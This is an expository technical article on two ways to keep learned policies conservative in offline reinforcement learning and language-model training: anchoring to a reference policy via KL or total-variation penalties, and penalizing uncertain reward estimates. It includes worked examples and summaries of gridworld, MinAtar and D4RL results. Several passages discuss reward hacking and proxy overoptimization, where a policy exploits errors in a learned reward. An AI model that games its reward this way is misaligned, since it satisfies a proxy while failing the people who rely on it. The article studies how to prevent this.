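# Anchoring to a trusted model versus penalizing uncertainty as two routes to conservative AI

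## Two ways to keep a learned policy cautious

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from data about actions and their results how to earn a high numerical reward. The rule it learns for choosing actions is its policy. A learned policy is least reliable in situations or with actions that the training data cover thinly or not at all (off-distribution), and optimization tends to push it toward them. Developers counter this in two ways. Anchoring limits or penalizes how far the new policy departs from a reference behavior. An uncertainty penalty allows such departures but lowers each action's estimated reward by an amount that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. Both methods are used in robot control and in training language models, and they fail under different conditions.

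### Policies, rewards and proxies

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines a policy as a rule that gives a probability to each available action in each state. In its medical example, the state is what a doctor knows from symptoms and tests, and the actions are the possible interventions. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action can be the whole answer. The value of a policy is the average reward it earns. In long tasks, rewards add up over many steps, but a single step is enough to show the main difficulty.

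Often the program cannot try out actions and must learn from a fixed set of past records, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls offline reinforcement learning. The result then depends on coverage, meaning how well the data include the actions a given policy would take. Hospital records, for example, may cover the standard treatment thousands of times and an unusual combination of drugs twice.

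The reward used in training is usually a proxy for the true reward, which is what people want. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer or a good picture, so developers train a model on human judgments, or pick something measurable, and optimize that. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) show that standard training of an image generator with a text-recognition score as the proxy produced noisy, unrealistic images with blurry backgrounds. They call a proxy hackable, relative to a reference policy, if some policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference does. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also measures failure against a base policy, and requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that policy produces. In its traffic example, average speed tracks commute times well under typical human driving, so it looks sensible to optimize,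 but the correlation may not hold once it is optimized. Overoptimization is the stage of training when the proxy still rises while the true reward falls.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose two actions are each worth 0, and the estimate of each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. Both estimates are unbiased, but the higher one is +1 in three cases out of four, so the action that looks better has an average estimated value of 0.5. More generally, Jensen's inequality implies that the expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least the maximum of their expectations. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) applies the same inequality to decisions that minimize a cost, and traces the name "optimizer's curse" to Smith and Winkler (2006).

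Uneven data make the problem worse. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) considers a multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state and several actions, each giving a random reward. A poor action with few observations may, by luck, have a higher average reward than the best action, no matter how well the data cover the best one.

A larger sample reduces luck of this kind, but estimates can also be wrong in ways that do not average out. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated refugee placement in a setting where no policy could raise employment above the level of random assignment. The usual method, which uses the same model of outcomes to choose a policy and to evaluate it, estimated gains of around 60%. Splitting the data, so that one model is used to choose the policy and another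 to evaluate it, does not reliably help, because both models can share a bias that is small on the historical data but large on the cases that a new policy brings about.

Levine and colleagues point out that trial and error would normally correct such mistakes, since the program would try the overrated action and get a poor result. A program that learns only from a fixed dataset can't try the action, so the mistake goes uncorrected. The same problem arises when a developer samples many answers from a language model and keeps the one with the top score. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found that accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% when the number of sampled answers reached 512.

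### Anchoring to a reference policy

Write r̂(a) for the estimated reward of action a, π for the new policy and π_ref for the reference policy, the one from which training measures distance. The usual form of anchoring is to

maximize E_π[r̂(a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E_π is the average over actions that the new policy takes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the same actions, of the logarithm of the density ratio π(a)/π_ref(a), which is an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. A policy that puts all its probability on an action the reference takes 1% of the time has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, so with β = 0.5 the penalty is 2.3 units of reward. If the reference never takes an action, the penalty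 for giving it any probability is infinite.

The best policy under this objective has a closed form:

π_opt(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r̂(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r̂(a) = β log(π_opt(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z. Put this into the objective and the terms in π_ref cancel, leaving

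β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π_opt and negative otherwise, so π_opt is the unique optimum.

He and colleagues rewrite the formula as a ratio between two actions. The odds of one against the other are their odds under the reference, multiplied by e raised to the difference in estimated reward divided by β. With β = 0.5, an estimated advantage of one unit multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4. If the reference gives two actions the same probability, which one the policy favors depends only on their estimated rewards. The formula does not account for how much data supports either estimate.

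Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same equation as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r̂/β) acts as the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. Training then amounts to variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior. On this reading, the penalty protects against errors in the reward and also preserves the variety of the original model. Without it, a language model would converge on the single answer with the highest reward, even if the reward were perfect. That may be reasonable for a system that must make one decision. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on settings such as β and does not explain why reward in experiments grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The more important limit for caution is that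 Bayes' rule gives a sound answer only if the evidence deserves the weight it gets, and here a reward estimate of 2.0 gets the same weight whether it is a wild guess or well measured.

### Penalizing uncertainty

The alternative is to lower the doubtful estimates before optimizing. If σ(a) is the standard deviation of the estimate for action a, the objective is to

maximize E_π[r̂(a) − k · σ(a)],

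where k sets the strength of the penalty. Levine and colleagues give one standard deviation below the mean, k = 1, as a natural choice. In practice σ often comes from an ensemble, several models trained for the same task, whose disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, subtract a multiple of the variance instead, which falls harder on the most uncertain actions.

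Penalizing uncertainty is the usual way to practice pessimism, which means choosing the policy that does best under a plausible low estimate of its value. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) describes the penalty as the exploration bonus of ordinary reinforcement learning with its sign flipped. A program that can experiment benefits from trying the actions it knows least about, but one that has only old records to learn from does better to avoid them.

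*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives a short proof of a guarantee for pessimism in the bandit case. Suppose L(a) is a valid lower bound on the true reward of each action a, and the policy chooses the action with the highest L. The chosen action's true reward is at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as any other action's lower bound. The chosen action can therefore fall short of another action by at most the gap between that other action's true reward and its lower bound. If the data cover one good action well, that action's gap is small, so the chosen action is nearly as good or better. Errors about the other actions, however large, don't weaken this guarantee as long as the bounds hold.

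### One example with three actions

The following numerical example applies both objectives to a choice among a familiar action A, a somewhat better but less common action B, and a rare action C whose estimate is badly wrong.

| Action | Reference probability | Estimated reward | Standard deviation | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
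| C | 0.01 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −5 |

A program that picks the option with the highest estimate always chooses C and earns −5. Imitating the reference earns 0.89 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.7 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.465 on average.

Anchoring at β = 0.5 multiplies each reference probability by exp(r̂/0.5). That gives A a weight of 0.89 × e¹ = 2.42, B a weight of 0.10 × e^1.4 = 0.41 and C a weight of 0.01 × e⁴ = 0.55. Dividing by their sum, 3.37, gives C a probability of about 16%. The penalty with k = 1 lowers the three estimates to 0.48, 0.65 and 0, so B has the highest. One can combine the two methods by putting the lowered estimates into the anchoring formula.

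| Policy | A | B | C | Average estimated reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.54 | 0.465 |
| Highest estimate | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | −5.00 |
| Anchoring, β = 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 16% | 0.77 | −0.37 |
| Penalty, k = 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Both | 86% | 14% | 0.4% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The anchored policy is a small case of overoptimization. Its estimated reward has risen from 0.54 to 0.77, while its true reward has dropped below zero. The KL divergence is only 0.32 nats, so it gives little warning of this drop. It is an average over actions, so it can be small even though the density ratio is 16 on the one action that matters.

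A different β would not help. At β = 2, C still has a probability of about 2%, and the policy's true value is 0.41. Because C has the highest estimate, every finite β raises its probability above 1%, and the loss from C always outweighs the gain from moving probability from A to B. With these numbers, anchoring can at best approach the reference policy's value of 0.465 as β grows without limit.

The penalty does well here even though the guarantee for pessimism does not strictly apply, since C's lowered estimate of 0 is still far above its true reward of −5. The choice requires only that C rank below B, which happens for any k above about 0.67. Adding the anchor to the penalty lowers the reward by 0.19, because the anchor keeps most of the probability on A. Someone who trusted the standard deviations completely would leave the anchor out.

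### What each method needs

Anchoring needs a reference policy worth copying. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that when the reference is poor, a strong penalty holds the new policy to poor behavior, while a weak one lets it exploit errors in the proxy reward. He et al. make a similar complaint about image generators, where the reference falls further behind as training goes on and the penalty slows improvement. Even excellent data do not remove the problem. Levine et al. imagine data from a policy that chose its actions uniformly at random. Such data have the best possible coverage, and ordinary methods can learn well from them, but a KL penalty would force the new policy to stay partly random.

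The uncertainty penalty does not require this of the reference, but it does need an uncertainty estimate that is high where the reward estimate is wrong and low for good actions. If the estimate is high for good actions too, the penalty will drive the policy away from them. Hahami and colleagues therefore make calibration a precondition of their method. Levine and colleagues think this requirement is much stricter than the one for exploration, which can still work when many of the options tried are bad. Writing in 2020, they judged that methods that constrain the policy or directly hold down its estimated values had so far done better than pure uncertainty penalties, because good uncertainty estimates were so hard to get from deep neural networks. In the refugee simulation, the false gains stayed stable when the researchers refitted the model on resampled data, which suggests that an ensemble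 of such refits could agree closely on a wrong answer.

Yu and colleagues object that a limit on distance alone holds back unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them, so it also blocks some that are better than the usual ones. Their method applies the penalty to each answer separately. The method of He and colleagues uses uncertainty to decide where the anchor applies. It compares the proxy's score for each image with the scores of two other reward models, and applies the KL penalty only to the images that the proxy rates suspiciously high by comparison, about 10% of each batch.

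### The trusted policy and the reference policy

A reference policy is usually worth copying because of its connection to a trusted policy, meaning behavior that people have reason to trust, such as that of careful human demonstrators. Training can seldom measure distance from the trusted policy directly, because nobody has a formula for what the demonstrators would do in every state, so the reference is often a learned imitation of them. Levine and colleagues note that an imitation can go wrong when people solve a problem in several distinct ways. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a model that can represent only one typical path may choose the middle, where the obstacle is.

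A policy can be close to an imitation of human demonstrators without being close to the demonstrators themselves. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a small example. Suppose the demonstrators' trusted policy never takes a certain action, but an imitation of it, unable to rule that action out, gives it a probability of 1%. The imitation is excellent by the usual measure, since the KL divergence of the trusted policy from the imitation is about 0.01 nats. A new policy identical to the imitation has zero KL divergence from it, but its KL divergence from the trusted policy is infinite because it sometimes takes the action that the demonstrators never would.

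The 1% for action C in the example above could have arisen this way. If the demonstrators never took C, a gap in the imitator's knowledge led the anchored policy to take it about one time in six.

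## Learning from a fixed dataset in a gridworld

A gridworld is a simulated board on which a program moves from square to square and collects rewards. It has so few states and actions that a researcher can count how often each one appears in the data and use the counts to calculate the uncertainty of every estimate. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, used a gridworld to compare anchoring with an uncertainty penalty on the same data. They proved that anchoring, which penalizes distance from a trusted model, is a crude form of uncertainty penalty, and expected it to become obsolete once researchers could measure a neural network's uncertainty.

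### The harm from a single overestimate

Their argument begins with a bound on regret, the gap in true value between the best option and the option chosen. Let f(x) be the true value of option x and f̂(x) its estimate. If x* has the highest true value and x̂ the highest estimate, then

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ min_x { [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + max_x { f̂(x) − f(x) }.

Because x̂ has the highest estimate, f̂(x̂) is at least f̂(x) for every x. The regret is therefore at most [f(x*) − f̂(x)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)]. This holds for every x, including the one that makes the first bracket smallest. The second bracket is at most the largest overestimate of any option.

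Underestimates enter the bound through a minimum, which stays small if one good option has a fair estimate, even when the estimates for nearly all the others are far too low. Overestimates enter through a maximum, so one large overestimate makes the bound large. In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, the estimate for C is 7 too high and the minimum is 0.7 − 2.0 = −1.3. The bound is therefore 7 − 1.3 = 5.7, which is exactly what a program loses by choosing C instead of B.

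Buckman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bandit of 1,000 arms that pay 0 or 1. One arm pays 99% of the time and the others 1% of the time. The dataset has 10,000 pulls of the good arm and one pull of each of the others. Choosing the arm with the highest average fails with a probability of more than 99.99%, because at least one bad arm will almost certainly have paid on its only pull and so have a perfect average, while the good arm's average will be about 0.99. Choosing the arm with the highest lower confidence bound solves the problem. At 99% confidence across all arms, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expectation) gives a margin of about 0.025 for the good arm and 2.5 for each of the others, so the good arm has by far the highest lower bound.

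Choosing a policy for a task with many states is similar to choosing among the unusually large number of arms in the example. An 8×8 board with four moves per square has 4⁶⁴ deterministic policies, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Buckman and colleagues give a plausibility argument, not a proof, that in most real tasks a method that chooses by estimated value alone will probably pick a bad policy, because the great majority of policies are bad and few have much data behind them.

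### Two penalties in the same equation

In a task with many steps, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The dataset supplies an average reward r_D(s,a) for each action in each state and the observed frequencies P_D(s′|s,a) of the states that followed. For a policy π, define

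B_πV(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · [ r_D(s,a) + γ · Σ_s′ P_D(s′|s,a) · V(s′) ].

This is the average immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A naive method estimates the value of π by solving V = B_πV, a fixed-point equation because V appears on both sides. The two cautious families subtract something at every state:

- uncertainty penalty: V(s) = B_πV(s) − α · u_π(s)
- anchoring: V(s) = B_πV(s) − α · TV_s(π, π_ref) / (1−γ)²

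Each method then selects the policy with the highest estimated value. The weight α runs from 0 to 1. The term u_π(s) is a high-probability limit on the error of the one-step calculation in state s. Hoeffding's inequality supplies one for a board with |S| states and |A| actions. For an action that the data include n times in that state, the limit is

u(s,a) = 1/(1−γ) · min{ 1, √( ln(2·|S|·|A|/δ) / (2n) ) },

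where δ is the accepted chance of error, and u_π(s) is the average of u(s,a) over the actions that π takes. In the anchored equation, π_ref gives each action the share it has in the data. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when they agree and 1 when they do not overlap. Buckman and colleagues call this family "proximal".

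Let μ_π be the total uncertainty that a policy accumulates over the states it would visit, and Δ_π its true shortfall from the best policy. With high probability, the regret of the uncertainty-penalty method is at most

min_π { Δ_π + (1+α) · μ_π } + (1−α) · max_π μ_π.

At α = 0 this is the bound for the naive method, which is small only if the value of every policy can be estimated accurately from the data. Setting α = 1 removes the maximum, so the bound is small if the value of even one good policy can be estimated accurately.

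### From an uncertainty penalty to a distance penalty

The link between the two families is easiest to see in a task with one step and rewards between 0 and 1, where the uncertainty of a policy is Σ_a π(a)·u(a). Compared with the reference policy, it changes by

Σ_a [π(a) − π_ref(a)] · u(a).

Some terms are negative, because the new policy takes some actions less often than the reference does. Leaving those terms out can only raise the sum. Replacing every remaining u(a) with 1, the largest error possible, can only raise it further. That leaves the sum of the positive differences in probability, which equals the total variation distance. So

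uncertainty of π ≤ uncertainty of π_ref + TV(π, π_ref).

The reference policy's uncertainty is the same for every π, so it does not affect which policy is chosen, and only a penalty on distance remains.

With many steps the argument is the same, but the uncertainty of later states has to be carried along. Write D(s) for the difference μ_π(s) − μ_ref(s). Subtracting the equation for one policy from the equation for the other gives

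D(s) = Σ_a [π(a|s) − π_ref(a|s)] · [u(s,a) + γ · Σ_s′ P_D(s′|s,a) · μ_ref(s′)] + γ · Σ_a π(a|s) · Σ_s′ P_D(s′|s,a) · D(s′).

Each u is at most 1/(1−γ), and the accumulated uncertainty is at most 1/(1−γ)². The second bracket is therefore at most 1/(1−γ) + γ/(1−γ)² = 1/(1−γ)². Dropping the negative differences as before leaves TV_s(π, π_ref)/(1−γ)² for each state the policy visits, which is the term in the anchored equation.

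Buckman and colleagues describe anchoring as an uncertainty penalty with a trivial uncertainty function, set to the same maximum everywhere. They also point out that subtracting the same constant from every policy's value changes nothing. But the distance penalty does have an effect, because the derivation discards the negative terms. The penalty applies in full to any probability the new policy adds to an action, and isn't reduced for probability it takes away from another. If the data include one action 10,000 times and another 10 times, moving a tenth of the probability from the rare action to the common one incurs the same penalty as moving it the other way.

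Most anchored methods use KL divergence, and Buckman and colleagues remark that the distances in common use can all serve as upper bounds on total variation (TV). For KL, Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(KL/2), and √(KL/2) is at most β·KL + 1/(8β) for any positive β. The usual KL penalty plus a constant is therefore also an upper bound on one-step uncertainty. The constant does not affect the choice of policy, but it weakens the guarantee. At β = 0.01 it is 12.5, which makes the bound useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

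Buckman and colleagues conclude from this result that uncertainty penalties are strictly better, because anyone using a distance penalty could replace its maximum with a tighter limit. This is true of the guarantees, provided that the tighter limit is valid, but it doesn't imply that the uncertainty penalty finds the better policy on every dataset. An uncertainty estimate that is too low would void the guarantee, a risk the distance penalty avoids by using the maximum.

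### Unlimited data and the threshold for imitation

The Hoeffding limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to a tenth. The distance penalty does not depend on the amount of data. Suppose a one-step task has two actions with values 0.9 and 0.6, each action appears in half of the data, and α = 0.4. Moving probability to the better action raises the expected reward by 0.3 per unit but raises the penalty by 0.4, so the anchored policy stays at an even split. Its expected reward remains 0.75 even after a billion observations have determined both values precisely. By then, an uncertainty penalty would be close to zero, and a policy trained with it would always take the better action.

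The same comparison of gain and penalty shows when anchoring becomes plain imitation. Moving a unit of probability between actions in a state incurs a penalty of α/(1−γ)². Buckman and colleagues show that the best anchored policy takes all the probability from any action whose estimated value is below the highest by more than this penalty, and gives it to the action with the highest estimate. Every other action keeps its reference probability. Since all values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), no gap can exceed 1/(1−γ). Once α reaches 1−γ, the penalty is at least that large, so no probability moves and the policy matches the reference.

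With γ = 0.99, the threshold is α = 0.01. However, the overestimation term in the regret bound for anchoring is guaranteed to disappear only at α = 1, which is a hundred times higher. At that strength, the method only copies the data.

With a total variation penalty, the policy also changes abruptly as α increases. With a one-step penalty on actions A, B and C, the policy puts all its probability on C, the action with the badly wrong estimate, when α is below 1.3. It puts 90% on C when α is between 1.3 and 1.5, and copies the reference when α is above 1.5. A KL penalty would shift the probabilities gradually, but it also ignores how reliable each estimate is.

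Buckman and colleagues also consider a dataset with a few expert demonstrations and many random actions. Imitation gets worse as the number of random actions grows, but an agent trained with an uncertainty penalty can still learn the expert's behavior, because the extra data do not make the expert's actions less certain.

### The gridworld and MinAtar experiments

Buckman and colleagues compared imitation, the naive method, anchoring and the uncertainty penalty in a gridworld with 64 squares and four possible moves, averaging results over 1,000 trials. One move in five went in a random direction. Each action in each square gave a reward of 0 or 1, with the average reward drawn at random from a distribution weighted toward high values. The discount factor γ was 0.99.

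One experiment fixed the dataset at 2,000 transitions, an average of about eight for each pair of square and move, and varied the policy that collected it from random to optimal. Another used a policy that moved randomly half the time and optimally otherwise, and increased the dataset from a single transition to 200,000. The results followed the pattern the theory predicts. The naive method needed varied data and did badly when the data came from a nearly deterministic policy. Imitation did as well as the policy it copied, and anchoring followed imitation closely but did somewhat better. As the dataset grew, the naive method and the uncertainty penalty approached the optimum, while anchoring leveled off below it. The uncertainty penalty did best overall.

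These experiments test the shape of the two penalties more than the guarantees. Buckman and colleagues folded all the constants into α and chose α = 1 for both methods by manual search. For anchoring, this corresponds to 0.0001 in the original equation, well below the imitation threshold. They note that tuning α requires trying policies in the real environment, which someone with only a fixed dataset cannot do.

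Buckman and colleagues then trained neural networks on four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 500,000 transitions per dataset and three trials per setting. The data came from a well-trained player whose moves they made increasingly random. The naive method did well on varied data and badly on data from the near-optimal player, and imitation did the reverse. Anchoring matched imitation on near-optimal data and improved on it somewhat when the data were more varied. On Freeway, however, the anchored policy barely improved on imitation. The data contained enough to learn the game, since the naive method played almost perfectly at intermediate levels of randomness. This is the weakness the theory describes, because the penalty stays the same however informative the data are. The researchers had tuned α only on Breakout, so a weaker penalty might have done better on Freeway.

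*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* left the uncertainty penalty out of its MinAtar tests, citing the lack of a sound way to compute one. Counts work on a board where each square has its own estimate. In a neural network, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, so the number of times a state appears in the data no longer shows how reliable its estimate is. The paper described the trivial maximum as the only valid uncertainty function available for neural networks in 2020, and did not consider ensemble disagreement well founded in theory. It still advised researchers to stop working on anchored methods and look for better uncertainty estimates, based on a proof and experiments on a board with 64 squares. On robot-control benchmarks, where both kinds of method run on neural networks, the comparison depends on how good the practical uncertainty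 estimates are.

### The case for greedy and optimistic rules

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, questioned whether pessimism has any special claim when the data are fixed. They studied bandits in which arm i has n_i observations, and rules that choose the arm with the highest value of

average reward of arm i + c/√n_i.

A negative c makes the rule pessimistic, c = 0 makes it greedy, and a positive c makes it optimistic. They proved that for given counts, no rule can keep its worst-case regret below a constant times 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of observations of the least-observed arm. They also proved that every rule in the family comes within a logarithmic factor of that limit, as long as c is not too far from zero. Pessimism is no better than greed or optimism by the standard of worst-case regret (minimax optimality).

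A case with two arms shows why. Suppose one arm has averaged 0.5 over thousands of pulls, and the other has been pulled only once. If the second arm is really worth 0.9, a pessimist passes it up and loses 0.4. If it is worth 0.1, an optimist picks it and loses 0.4. A greedy program can make either mistake, depending on the result of that one pull. All three rules can therefore lose 0.4 in the worst case, so worst-case loss doesn't distinguish them.

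No rule wins under a finer standard either. Xiao and colleagues showed that for any rule, there are problems on which its regret is arbitrarily many times that of another minimax-optimal rule. Which rule does well depends on which arms the data cover. Pessimism needs plenty of data on at least one good arm, while optimism needs enough data on every arm worse than some good one to rule those arms out.

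The condition for pessimism is usually easier to meet. Xiao and colleagues assumed that the well-observed arms are a random subset of all the arms, then compared the regret bounds of the pessimistic and optimistic rules. With ten arms, five of them well observed, the pessimistic rule has the smaller bound with a probability of at least 251/252. With two arms, that probability is only one half. In simulations with 100 arms, pessimism did best both when 30% of the data came from the best arm and when 30% came from the tenth-best. Optimism did best when the data included almost nothing from the good arms.

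A different objection comes from researchers who judge a rule by its average performance under a prior, a probability distribution over the problems it may face. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) argues that choosing the highest lower confidence bound is the wrong way to minimize regret under a prior, and proposes minimizing an upper bound on that regret directly. In simulations for *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), a greedy rule performed better on average than a pessimistic one over bandits drawn from the prior. A greedy rule is safer here because the prior already moderates estimates based on little data. In the bandit with 1,000 arms, a prior that treats every payment rate as equally likely would give an arm that paid on its only pull an expected rate of 2/3, well below the good arm's 0.99. This protection depends on how accurate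 the prior is, however, and the simulations drew their problems from the same prior that the method assumed.

### Coverage of one good policy

Pessimism regains its advantage if we assume that the data cover a good policy. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* measures coverage with a coefficient C^π, the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often policy π would produce the pair to how often it occurs in the data. Single-policy coverage requires C^π to be small for one good policy, usually the best one, while all-policy coverage requires it to be small for every policy. In the bandit with 1,000 arms, the coefficient is about 1.1 for the good arm and 10,999 for each of the others, so the data have good single-policy coverage but very poor all-policy coverage.

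In the two-arm case, if we assume that the data cover the best arm, the arm pulled once cannot be worth 0.9, because the best arm would then have almost no data. The remaining danger is that a bad arm looks good by luck, and pessimism protects against this. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* proves that the greedy rule can still have an expected regret of almost 0.3, however large the dataset, even when the best arm supplies about 91% of the data. The pessimistic rule's regret, by contrast, shrinks roughly as √(C/N), where C is the coefficient of the best arm and N is the number of observations. When C is 2 or more, no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

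In *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) explain that this result is consistent with that of Xiao and colleagues, because one analysis holds the coverage coefficient fixed and the other does not. (Szepesvari is an author of both papers.) They add a practical argument for pessimism. Organizations often want a new policy to be at least as good as the one that produced the data, and pessimistic rules do well by that measure. If the program can keep learning after deployment, this advantage fades, because an optimistic rule eventually finds good arms that the old data missed.

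These guarantees depend heavily on the assumption of coverage. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that when the coefficient is infinite, meaning the target policy does things that never occur in the data, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

When coverage is very good, imitation can beat the uncertainty penalty. If the best arm supplies more than half of the data, a program can choose the arm with the most pulls, and its expected regret falls exponentially with the size of the dataset. With 100 observations and a best arm that supplies 80% of them, that regret is below one in a billion, while √(C/N) is about 0.11. If the best arm supplies less than half of the data, this rule can fail completely. A very large uncertainty penalty produces the same choice, because the arm with the most pulls has the smallest penalty. But *Bridging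 Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* proves that no single setting of the penalty is optimal both above and below one half. This conflict occurs only in problems with one state. With two or more states and one decision in each, a pessimistic rule achieves the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, across the whole range of coverage without knowing C in advance.

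## Offline reinforcement learning on robot-control benchmarks

D4RL is a collection of fixed datasets, mostly from simulated robots, that researchers have used since 2020 to compare offline reinforcement learning methods. Its actions are continuous, such as the torques at a robot's joints, so uncertainty estimates have to come from neural networks instead of counts. The benchmark therefore tests the prediction by Buckman and colleagues that uncertainty penalties would make anchored methods obsolete, which has not happened so far. Uncertainty penalties do best on varied data, while ReBRAC, a carefully built anchored method, does best on narrow expert data and in the harder mazes, and uses far fewer networks.

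### Staying near the data's actions

Most of these methods train two kinds of network. A critic, Q(s,a), estimates the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and an actor, π(s), learns to choose actions with high estimated values. For each recorded step, the critic learns to match a target, the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state and action. The next state comes from the data, but the next action comes from the actor, and the data may not cover it. If the critic overestimates that action, the error enters the target and spreads to earlier steps.

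Behavior Regularized Actor-Critic (BRAC), from 2019, can penalize distance from the data in both networks. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two penalties, which in slightly simplified notation are:

- actor: maximize Q(s, π(s)) − β₁ · F(π(s), a)
- critic: match Q(s,a) to r + γ · [Q(s′, a′) − β₂ · F(a′, a_next)]

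Here a and a_next are the recorded actions in states s and s′, a′ is the actor's choice in s′, and F is a distance measure. The actor's penalty discourages departures from the data in the current state. The critic's penalty lowers the value of actions that lead to later departures. BRAC originally gave both penalties the same weight. Its developers tried the KL divergence and two other distances, and none had a consistent advantage.

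TD3+BC, from 2021, keeps only the actor's penalty and uses the squared distance between actions for F. (TD3 is a standard actor-critic algorithm, and BC stands for behavior cloning, or imitation of the recorded actions.) Squared distance is closely related to KL divergence, which for two normal distributions with the same variance σ² equals the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². As with the imitation of drivers described earlier, the penalty can be smallest at a compromise that nobody chose, such as 0 when half of the recorded actions are −1 and half are +1.

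Tarasov and colleagues built ReBRAC by adding the critic's penalty back to TD3+BC, with its own weight. They also adopted several design choices that had become common in the field, including deeper networks, larger batches of data on some tasks, and layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the critic. In mazes, they also raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999.

### Penalizing disagreement

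MOPO, from 2020, trains an ensemble of models to predict the result of each action. It then trains a policy partly on experience that these models generate, and subtracts a penalty from the reward where their predictions are uncertain. Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024), in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write MOPO's penalty as the variance of the predicted next state. That penalty can apply to uncertainty that has little effect on reward, such as uncertainty about the exact position of a limb that is about to swing forward anyway.

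A later method, MOBILE, samples ten possible next states and uses the variance of the resulting critic targets instead. Akgül and colleagues argue that such samples are too noisy. They derive a limit on regret for methods of this kind that grows with the largest possible return. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, that return is about 1,170 at a discount factor of 0.99. With ten samples and networks of ordinary size, the limit far exceeds that return, so it guarantees nothing. Their own method approximates the spread of the critic's output without sampling, and they report that it learns faster.

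SAC-N, from 2021, uses no model of the environment. It trains N critics and uses their lowest estimate in the target, which acts as a penalty that grows with their disagreement. If the estimates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the lowest of 2 is on average 0.56σ below the mean, the lowest of 10 is 1.54σ below, and the lowest of 500 is 3.04σ below. The number of critics therefore controls the strength of the uncertainty penalty, as k does, and a stronger penalty requires many more networks. EDAC, introduced alongside SAC-N, adds a training term that makes the critics respond differently to small changes in the action. This increases their disagreement about actions outside the data, so EDAC needs fewer critics.

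### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from 2020, has features of both approaches. As its critic fits the usual targets, an extra term pushes down the estimated values of all actions, especially the highest, and pushes up those of actions in the data. Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that one can view this as an uncertainty penalty, combined with a term that favors varied actions, in which the uncertainty is

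u(s,a) = π(a|s)/π_data(a|s) − 1.

Here π_data is the policy that collected the data. Like an uncertainty penalty, this penalty lowers the estimated values of individual actions, but its size depends on the density ratio. In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, the anchored policy took C 16% of the time, compared with 1% for the reference policy, so u would be 15 for C. The probability of A fell from 89% to 72%, so u would be −0.19 for A, and its estimated value would rise slightly. Like the distance penalty in the gridworld, u does not shrink as the dataset grows.

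Averaged over the new policy's actions, CQL's penalty is a distance:

Σ_a π(a) · [π(a)/π_data(a) − 1] = Σ_a [π(a) − π_data(a)]² / π_data(a).

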